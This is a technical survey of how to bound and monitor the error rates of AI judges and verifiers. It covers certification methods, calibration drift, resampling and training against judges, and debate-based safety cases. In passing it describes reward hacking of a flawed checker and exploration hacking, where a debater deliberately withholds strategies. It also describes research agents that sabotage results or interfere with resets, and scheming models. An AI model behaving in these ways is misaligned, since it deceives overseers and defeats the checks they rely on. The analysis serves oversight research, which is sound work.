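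Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, in 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit. With limits of 20% or less, the most successful of three bounds could certify a threshold in only 80 combinations. Certification succeeded without setting any answers aside for structured data extraction, where the average error was about 3%, but never succeeded for NQ-Open, where about 80% of answers were wrong.

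The same applies to judges whose confident verdicts are often wrong. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) examined 17,420 cases in which 13 models assessed their own answers. Average confidence was only half a percentage point higher for correct assessments than for incorrect ones. In 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset, the model was more confident when it was wrong. Among the cases with the most reliable reference labels, 38% of assessments made with confidence of 0.9 or above were wrong.

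To get from 38% to a 10% limit, a system would have to set aside at least 31% of those confident verdicts, even if the scores ranked them perfectly. With scores this uninformative, it would probably have to set aside nearly all of them. Such a judge needs either better verdicts or a better confidence score, for example from a probe or from agreement with a different kind of check. A fixed-order test is still useful here because it will usually certify no threshold, instead of returning one that looks safe but isn't.

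### Decisions that arrive one at a time

The methods so far set the threshold only once. But new labels keep arriving, and a user may want to recalculate the threshold every week. Each recalculation is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck, so the 5% limit on that risk no longer holds over time.

In May 2026, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, proposed a method whose guarantee covers every moment at once. It decides which of a model's answers to release, using a fixed list of possible thresholds. For each threshold, it keeps a running score that starts at 1 and works like the winnings from a series of bets that the threshold is safe. Whenever an answer's confidence meets the threshold, the score is multiplied by

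1 + λα if the answer is right, or 1 − λ(1 − α) if it is wrong,

where α is the limit and λ is the size of the bet, set before the outcome is known. If the threshold is unsafe, these bets lose or break even on average. A result known as Ville's inequality then says that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the user watches. A score of 20 is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe.

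With a 10% limit and λ = 0.5, each right answer raises the score by 5% and each wrong one cuts it by 45%. The score reaches 20 after 62 right answers in a row, and each wrong answer cancels about 12 right ones. Khosravi and Huo used 15 thresholds, which raises the required score from 20 to about 490, and reaching that takes 128 right answers in a row. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has reached the required score, and releases nothing until one has.

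The theorem allows the wrong share of released answers to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as releases accumulate, so the guarantee is weakest at the start. In 480 simulated runs on eight datasets, however, the share never exceeded the limit. On medical exam questions, where the model was wrong 31.5% of the time and the limit was 20%, the method released 39% of answers, and 11% of those were wrong. In a harder test with 16 deliberately unfavourable orderings of the questions, it again stayed within the limit, but it released no answers in nine of them.

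The experiments used deterministic checks, such as comparing an answer with a key, to determine whether each answer was right. Khosravi and Huo leave the extension to imperfect checkers, including model-based judges, as an open problem. The method is mainly useful when a reliable check comes after an answer is released, because an operator who could run the check beforehand could withhold the answers that failed.

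The method also needs the outcomes of answers it did not release, to determine whether a lower threshold would be safe. Kotte proved that if conditions can change arbitrarily, a system that gets feedback only on the answers it releases can't guarantee the limit at all times unless it releases nothing. In 16 tests that calibrated on one dataset and then switched to another, a fixed threshold and a common method that adjusts the threshold using feedback on released answers each broke the limit in 14. A monitor that received every outcome never broke it, because it abstained whenever it could not certify the error rate.

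Escalating the judge's unsure cases to humans produces the opposite gap in the feedback. Reviewers label those cases, but no one checks the confident approvals, which are the ones the limit covers. The operator can't tell from those labels whether the share of wrong approvals is still within the limit, and so also has to send reviewers a random sample of the confident approvals.

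## When a calibrated rate stops applying

Every bound and correction so far assumes that the answers a judge grades in use resemble those in its calibration set. The false acceptance rate can change if the mix of errors changes or if the judge itself does, for example when its developer updates the model. A larger calibration set doesn't protect against either change. Suppose calibration put the rate below 1%, but 5% of the wrong answers in use are of a kind missing from the calibration set. The judge might accept all of that 5%, so the bound rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%.

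### A new subject or task

A September 2026 audit, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction to a judge's confidence scores, fitted on one task, still works on another. Thirteen judges estimated the probability that an answer was right, on eight tasks that included school mathematics, programming and summarisation. Two small models each wrote 40 answers per task. The audit covered 1,176 combinations of judge, answer-writing model and pair of tasks.

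Both main corrections first convert a confidence c to log-odds, log[c / (1 − c)]. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, which can pull overconfident scores toward 50%. Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another, so it can also shift every score up or down. The table covers the main 448 combinations, with eight small judges and one generator. A correction counted as harmful if it gave a worse Brier score than the judge's raw confidence, which averaged 0.414.

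| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

The 34% and 9% compared in the abstract come from different methods as well as different labels. With the method held fixed, using labels from the new task made a large difference for Platt scaling and a small one for temperature scaling. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its added constant carries over the base rate of the first task. In a fifth of the fits, the multiplier was almost zero, so every answer got nearly the same probability.

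Platt scaling fitted on another task could do more harm to better judges. It did harm in 55% of cases for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores worse on average, while using 16 labels from the new task improved them.

The difference in accuracy between the two tasks did not reliably predict whether Platt scaling would help. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 for the second generator. The researchers also proved that no method can guarantee a good correction from unlabelled answers alone. Suppose two new tasks look identical and the judge gives every answer the same score, but 25% of the answers are right in one task and 75% in the other. Any method must return the same probability for both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

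Even a good correction can make a system's decisions worse if the system keeps its old threshold. Temperature scaling changes the judge's scores but not how it ranks the answers. With Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks and the acceptance threshold kept at 0.5, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions rose.

The audit had only 24 test answers per task, so the result for any single pair of tasks is noisy. It also measured confidence scores rather than false acceptance rates. Still, it supports labeling some answers from the new task, even just a few, before relying on the old calibration.

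### Sampling until the judge approves

Many systems keep generating answers to a question until the judge approves one. For any single question, the approved answer is equally likely to be wrong however many tries it took, because each try is independent of the others.

Across many questions, the number of tries matters a lot. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are easy, and the generator gets them right 50% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets them right 1% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, 5% of approvals on easy questions are wrong, compared with 84% on hard ones.

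| Maximum tries per question | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 | 37 | 13% |
| 3 | 429 | 92 | 18% |
| 10 | 511 | 216 | 30% |
| 100 | 555 | 444 | 44% |

With one try, the judge approves answers to half of the easy questions but only 6% of the hard ones. After ten tries, nearly all the easy questions have an approved answer, so almost every further approval is on a hard question. Going from 10 tries to 100 adds 44 correct approved answers and about 227 wrong ones. The judge's false acceptance rate stays at 5%, but the share of approved answers that are wrong rises, so an estimate of that share from single answers would be far too low for this system.

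The number of tries is therefore evidence about the question. In this example, an approval on the first try has a 13% chance of being wrong, one on the fifth try 52%, and one on the tenth 82%. If a wrong approval does c times as much harm as a right one does good, another try is worthwhile only if an approval on that try would have less than a 1 / (1 + c) chance of being wrong. With c = 4, the limit is 20%, and the system should stop after two tries.

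In October 2026, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, published an exact formula for the chance that such a system returns a right answer within N tries:

[p × (1 − b) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a.

Here p is the generator's chance of answering the question correctly, and a and b are again the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates. The first bracket is the share of approved answers that are correct, and the second is the chance that the judge approves at least one answer. The second bracket approaches 1 as N grows, so the first sets the ceiling on the success rate. This ceiling is 95% for the easy questions and 16% for the hard ones.

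The formula applies to one question at a time, so averaging the questions' difficulty first gives the wrong result. The generator in the example is right 25.5% of the time overall. With that average, the formula would predict that 13% of approved answers are wrong, however many tries the system allowed. Real questions also vary this much in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them, but the actual figure was 61%.

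*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) described the effect of repeated sampling well before this formula. Models wrote short programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, and a much larger set of tests then determined whether that program was correct. The share of approved programs that were wrong rose with the number of tries, because most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

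In February 2026, Rao, Yu and colleagues checked the pattern with human graders in *Mining or Synthesis?*. Qwen3-8B answered each mathematics problem up to eight times, and a program compared the final answers with a key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many tries it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three mathematicians then graded 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group each answer came from. Two model judges graded 1,000 per group.

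| Share of accepted answers graded as wrong | 2 tries | 3–4 tries | 5–8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7% | 10% | 13% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, although the step from 28% to 35% could be. The rates themselves are harder to interpret because the program checked only final answers, while the model judges were told to fail answers with unsound reasoning too. If the mathematicians used the same standard as the model judges, many of the answers they failed may have had a correct final result. Only one person graded each answer, so there is no measure of how often graders would have disagreed. The model judges found the same trend but far fewer errors than the mathematicians, so using them to audit the program would have made its error rate look much lower.

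Other systems generate a fixed number of answers and return the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grows, success depends more on how accurate the judge is on the highest-scoring answers, where calibration data are usually scarce. In Iyengar's data, selecting the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time on one mathematics benchmark, compared with about 81% for selection by model judges. On a set of hard science questions, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to a model judge.

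### Training against the judge

When a judge supplies the reward in training, the generator learns to produce more of whatever the judge accepts. Whether this helps depends on how the judge's false acceptances are distributed, which its error rates don't measure.

In the running example, the generator gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and the judge approves right answers 95% of the time. Suppose that each round of training makes the generator reproduce the mix of answers that the judge approved. If every wrong answer has a 20% chance of approval, the share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 12% after one round and 3% after two. But if the judge always approves the same 80 wrong answers and rejects the rest, the share falls to 12% after one round, then rises to 13% after two and 15% after five, because the judge still rejects 5% of right answers in each round.

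The judge's false acceptance rate also jumps from 20% to 100% after the first round, because the generator now makes only errors that the judge misses. In real training, a generator that learns from right answers may also stop making some of those errors. But the example shows how training can make a calibrated rate useless even while the generator improves.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi found the same contrast. Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a Youden's J of only 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. In another study, researchers planted a flaw in the checker so that it rewarded any answer containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

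A flaw does this much damage only if the generator finds it and is rewarded reliably enough to learn to exploit it. The model did not learn to exploit a planted flaw that worked only half the time. In a study of programming tasks with incomplete tests, false acceptances raised the training score without changing accuracy on new tasks, and did not become more common over 800 training steps. Judges can also accept text with no content, and a generator may discover this during training.

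A judge's average accuracy only roughly predicts what happens when a generator is trained against it. In one comparison, judges with accuracy of at most 81% left the generator worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. But a judge that had resisted deliberate attacks still failed when a generator trained against it. In a study of medical answers, a weak judge checked responses against a list of criteria. Wrong credits grew from 39% to 65% of the criteria it newly credited during training. A strong judge showed no such trend.

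Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training. Few studies have done this, so it is unclear how quickly a judge's rates usually change. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Stronger generators

A judge's false acceptance rate can rise even if nobody trains the generator against it. As generators improve, they tend to stop making plain mistakes first, so a larger share of their remaining errors are subtle. In the earlier example, the judge accepts 10% of 300 plain errors and 50% of 100 subtle ones, for a false acceptance rate of 20%. Suppose a better generator makes only 30 plain errors and 50 subtle ones in 1,000 answers. The judge now accepts 3 + 25 = 28 of 80 wrong answers, or 35%, although it catches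 the same share of each kind of error as before.

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured such a rise by using the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, to check answers to school mathematics questions by Qwen2.5 generators of different sizes. The judge accepted 12% of wrong answers from the smallest generator (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% from the 14-billion-parameter one. The rates for the three largest generators were too close to tell apart. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak generators and 83% from strong ones. These results are consistent with Hard2Verify, where the weakest generator's errors were the easiest for judges to catch.

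Fixed software tests show the same pattern. Iyengar found that the standard tests for a programming benchmark accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have higher "false positive rates" on the same benchmark, because they use the term for the share of approved programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a stronger model even when the tests miss more of its errors. If a weak model is right 30% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs, about 10% of the approved programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs, only about 3% are wrong.

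Faulty labels may explain part of the rise, because correct answers that the key marks as wrong make up a larger share of the apparent errors when the generator is strong. Gupta and Joshi cite a check on a similar programming benchmark, which found that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were actually wrong.

For judges that give scores, a fixed threshold can cause part of the problem. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score answers without writing a verdict. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When the threshold was reset for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. Apparently the larger model's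 answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong.

A stronger judge can also help. On harder mathematics questions, Rajput and colleagues reduced the false acceptance rate from 42% to about 5% by replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it also rejected about 15% of the right ones.

### Keeping the rate up to date

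The judge's own verdicts can't show that its error rate has changed. Rajput and colleagues ran a system in which GPT-4o-mini checked a small model's answers, a stronger model replaced the rejected ones, and the small model trained on the replacements. The training made the small model worse. In each round, between 14% and 32% of the answers that users would receive were wrong, but the judge's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, so the exact pattern of errors may not repeat, but the gap is too large to be sampling error.

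The calibration set should contain the final outputs of the whole system. If the system tries up to ten times and returns the first answer the judge approves, experts should label answers produced that way. The binomial bound then applies to the answers users receive. Experts need to label a new set if the generator, the judge, the maximum number of tries or the type of question changes.

Experts can detect other changes by regularly labelling a random sample of approvals. Suppose calibration found that 12% of approvals were wrong, and experts check 50 new approvals every week. If they raise an alarm whenever 11 or more are wrong, they would have about a 92% chance of detecting a rise to 30% in the first week, but only a 42% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Even if nothing changed, they would raise an alarm in 3% of weeks, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 82%.

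The running score from the previous section avoids this problem if we use it to bet that the error rate has risen. The score starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.88 for every wrong approval and by 0.88 for every right one, and triggers an alarm at 20. As long as the true share of wrong approvals is at most 12%, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%. If the share rises to 30%, the alarm takes about 30 checked approvals on average, and if it rises to 20%, about 125. To track the false acceptance rate as well, experts need to label some of the rejected answers.

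Auditing detects a problem but may do little to fix it. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, training on corrections from a random audit of 40% of the answers lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most of the audited answers were not ones the judge had wrongly accepted.

As with types of error, an operator who labels each type of question separately can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. In the example with easy and hard questions, a system that tries up to ten times gets 31% of its approvals from hard questions, and 30% of all its approvals are wrong. If hard questions supplied half of the approvals, the share of wrong approvals would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 84%, or about 44%. If nobody can tell in advance which questions are hard, the number of tries can serve as a rough guide.

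Pooled rates can also mislead when the mix stays the same. On hard science questions, Iyengar used a judge's average error rates to predict how much a majority vote of nine judge calls would improve on a single call. With 64 candidate answers per question, the average rates predicted a gain of 10 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Rates measured separately for each question in the calibration set predicted a gain of 4.6.

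The drawback is that each group needs its own labels. If experts check 50 approvals from a group and find none wrong, the 95% upper bound for that group is still 5.8%. A group with no labels has no useful bound, so its approvals should go to human reviewers until enough of them have labels.

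## What a bounded error rate can support in an argument that an AI system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. A bounded error rate can be one of its premises, but the developer also has to show that the bound will last and that the remaining errors are tolerable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

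The company would train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right. They narrow the dispute to a point simple enough for a human to check, such as which version of a software library is installed. A human, or a model that imitates one, decides who is right on that point, and training rewards the winner.

The argument has four premises:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
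2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a set limit during deployment.
4. A system with that share of errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The error rate here is the share of all the system's outputs that are wrong. If a judge screens the outputs, the equivalent rate is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved. In the running example, this rate is 8%, while the false acceptance rate is 20%.

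Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in production.

### Which premises labelled data can support

Labelled answers provide little evidence about the first premise. A debater might deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn more reward, such as pointing out a certain kind of flaw, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking. Its score on a labelled test could be the same whether the debater had no better strategies left or was holding some back. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of reliable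 checks a major gap.

The second premise rests partly on a mathematical proof, which has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as an impractically long process in which humans judge every possible argument and counterargument. In older forms of debate, a dishonest debater could split an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side could find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version in which one debater proposes subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. The first debater then has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, so a flaw that nobody can find counts against the argument containing it.

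This version also rejects some true claims when every efficient argument for them depends on very precise probabilities. Its guarantee holds only on average over questions drawn from a given distribution, so it does not apply to any particular question.

The second premise also depends on accurate human judges, and here labelled data help directly. Developers can hold trial debates on questions with known answers, for example in mathematics, and bound how often the judge picks the wrong side. But judges who do well in mathematics may do worse on questions without checkable answers, where they may have unnoticed biases. It is also unclear how low their error rate has to be.

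If developers use a model in place of the human judges, they have to test the model too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that models and humans behave alike.

For the third premise, Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training. The company would use debates to assess every answer and action during deployment, and would regularly retrain the system on the results. This corrects only the errors that the debates catch, and training rewards any error the judge misses. Random audits by experts, described in the previous section, could provide separate evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools that later oversee AI, those tools are no longer an independent safeguard.

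Labelled data can supply the error rate for the fourth premise, but not the harm that each error could do.

### A thousand errors in a million decisions

If 0.1% of a million decisions are wrong approvals, there will be about 1,000 wrong approvals. Suppose 1,000 of the million decisions are consequential, and a wrong approval does 1,000 units of harm in those decisions and one unit in the rest.

| | Errors scattered at random | Errors all on consequential decisions |
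|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong approvals of consequential decisions | about 1 | 1,000 |
| Total harm | about 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

The error rate is the same in both columns, but the harm differs by a factor of 500. A random calibration set would do little to distinguish the two cases. If experts checked 2,995 randomly chosen decisions and found no wrong approvals, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 0.1%. But only about three of those decisions would be consequential, and with no errors in three decisions, the upper bound for that group would still be 63%. Getting that bound below 1% would take 299 consequential decisions with no errors, and someone would have to recognise in advance which decisions were consequential.

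An average is enough only when no small number of decisions matters much. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls such settings low-stakes. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the number of decisions before retraining takes new data into account. With a perfect training signal, the aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to be at most on the order of ρk√T. Buhl and colleagues add a term for a training signal that leaves a share ε of decisions wrong:

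total loss ≈ ρk√T + ρεT.

With a million decisions and ε = 0.1%, the two terms are 1,000 × kρ and 1,000 × ρ, ignoring constants. With 100 times as many decisions, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold, so in the long run the errors that the training signal misses matter more than the delay in retraining. The bound is reassuring only if ρ is tiny, because if a single decision could cause a disaster, the bound for a million decisions would allow 1,000 disasters.

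Since nobody knows where the judges fail, Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. They argue that sabotaging a paper would take at least Z bad actions in a single run, which is more than the agent's error rate would allow.

Whether this works depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose the million decisions are 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, with 1,000 errors in total, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in a given run would be about one in nine million. But the average error rate alone can't rule out that the same 1,000 errors fall ten at a time in 100 runs, in which case 10% of the runs would be sabotaged.

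A developer could avoid assuming independence within a run by counting each run as one observation, just as several answers to the same problem can be counted as one. The runs must also be isolated from each other, because an agent that interfered with the resets could spread its sabotage over several runs.

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails if a few errors can do great harm, because retraining would come too late. They suggest that human judges may make fewer mistakes when an error is more serious, so that the errors they miss would be minor. This seems reasonable for accidental errors, since serious ones are often easier to notice. It is much less reassuring if the system is looking for serious errors its judges will miss.

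### Tolerating judge errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a way for debate to cope with judges who are wrong on some unknown questions. The proposal assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution. The debater attacking a claim may choose any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution and replace the judge's answers to them. The defender can then win only with an argument that holds under every such replacement.

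For example, suppose ε is 1%. A defender has several arguments, each sufficient to prove the claim, and each relies on a different kind of question that makes up 0.4% of the distribution. The attacker can overturn the answers to two kinds of question (0.8%) but not three (1.2%), so the defender needs at least three arguments. The rule protects against judge errors on any questions, because the attacker could have chosen exactly the questions that the judges get wrong. Irving's result is for debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is less clear what happens with realistic debaters.

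A limit on the judges' error rate also depends on the distribution of questions over which it is measured. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer their disputes so that most of the questions reaching the judges came from that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters send to the judges, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. Whichever distribution they use, the limit is still an assumption.

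In a reply to the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving gave two options. One is to pay for more accurate answers, for example from teams of experts with more time, to estimate the judges' error rate. This requires knowing the distribution, and it won't reveal mistakes that the experts make too. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate that the developer can tolerate while the system still makes progress, but the judges' true error rate could be higher.

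Dai also pointed out that the questions relevant to one difficult claim may be a tiny share of all questions. The attacker could then overturn every answer the defender needs, and the debate would reject the claim even if it were true. Raising ε makes such false rejections more common.

### When checked results share an error

A company deciding whether to deploy a new model will probably combine many research results. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this can go badly wrong when AI agents do much of the research, even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty and no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, their combined evidence is much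 weaker than it seems.

Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and the theory has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, a scheming model is half as likely as a safe one to produce each paper's reassuring result. If it is wrong, both are equally likely to produce it. On its own, each paper multiplies the odds of scheming by

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

Treating the papers as independent gives 0.55^10, or a 0.25% chance of scheming. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct factor is

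0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1 = 0.101,

which gives a 9% chance. Each paper allowed for the theory's 10% chance of being wrong, yet the combined estimate was too low by a factor of 36. More papers based on the same theory could never bring the chance below 9%.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation. AI agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Papers, like judges on a panel, can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Choosing a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an AI agent chooses them, the assessment depends on its judgement instead.

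As with joint approval by several judges, a bound on errors in individual papers still limits the chance that all ten are unsound, however their errors are correlated. But it doesn't cover the example above, where every paper is sound within its stated uncertainty and the mistake comes from combining them.

Scientists usually correct such mistakes when later experiments or real-world failures expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this, because a company might deploy a dangerous model before discovering the mistake.

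### Known answers and smaller questions

The best reply is that developers can test judges and research agents on tasks with known answers and rely on their skill carrying over to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts find hard to judge. Another option is to use finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training cutoff.

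Applying an error bound from tasks with known answers to a new safety question assumes that the judge does as well on questions nobody has settled. The settled questions may have been settled partly because they are easier. The assumption is hard to test, since measuring the judge's performance on unsettled questions would require their answers. A good enough theory of how models generalise could help, but researchers don't have one yet.

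Alternatively, developers can split a hard question into parts that humans can check, as debate does. This assumes that the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but some may still be difficult, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. In the experiments that Buhl and colleagues cite, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but it had not done so when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

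Splitting the question also works only if someone can combine the answers correctly. This is simple if the parts form a deductive argument, because the conclusion follows when every part is true. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors may be correlated, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't handle this well. In the example with ten papers, reviewers could assess every paper correctly and still arrive at 0.25% instead of 9%.

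The two approaches can support each other. Developers can check whether skill on easier tasks carries over to a hard task if splitting the hard task into parts makes it possible to grade. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can combine evidence about correlated events whose outcomes are known. But calibrating the safety assessments themselves would require many earlier assessments with known outcomes, and some of those outcomes might become known only after a company had deployed an unsafe model.
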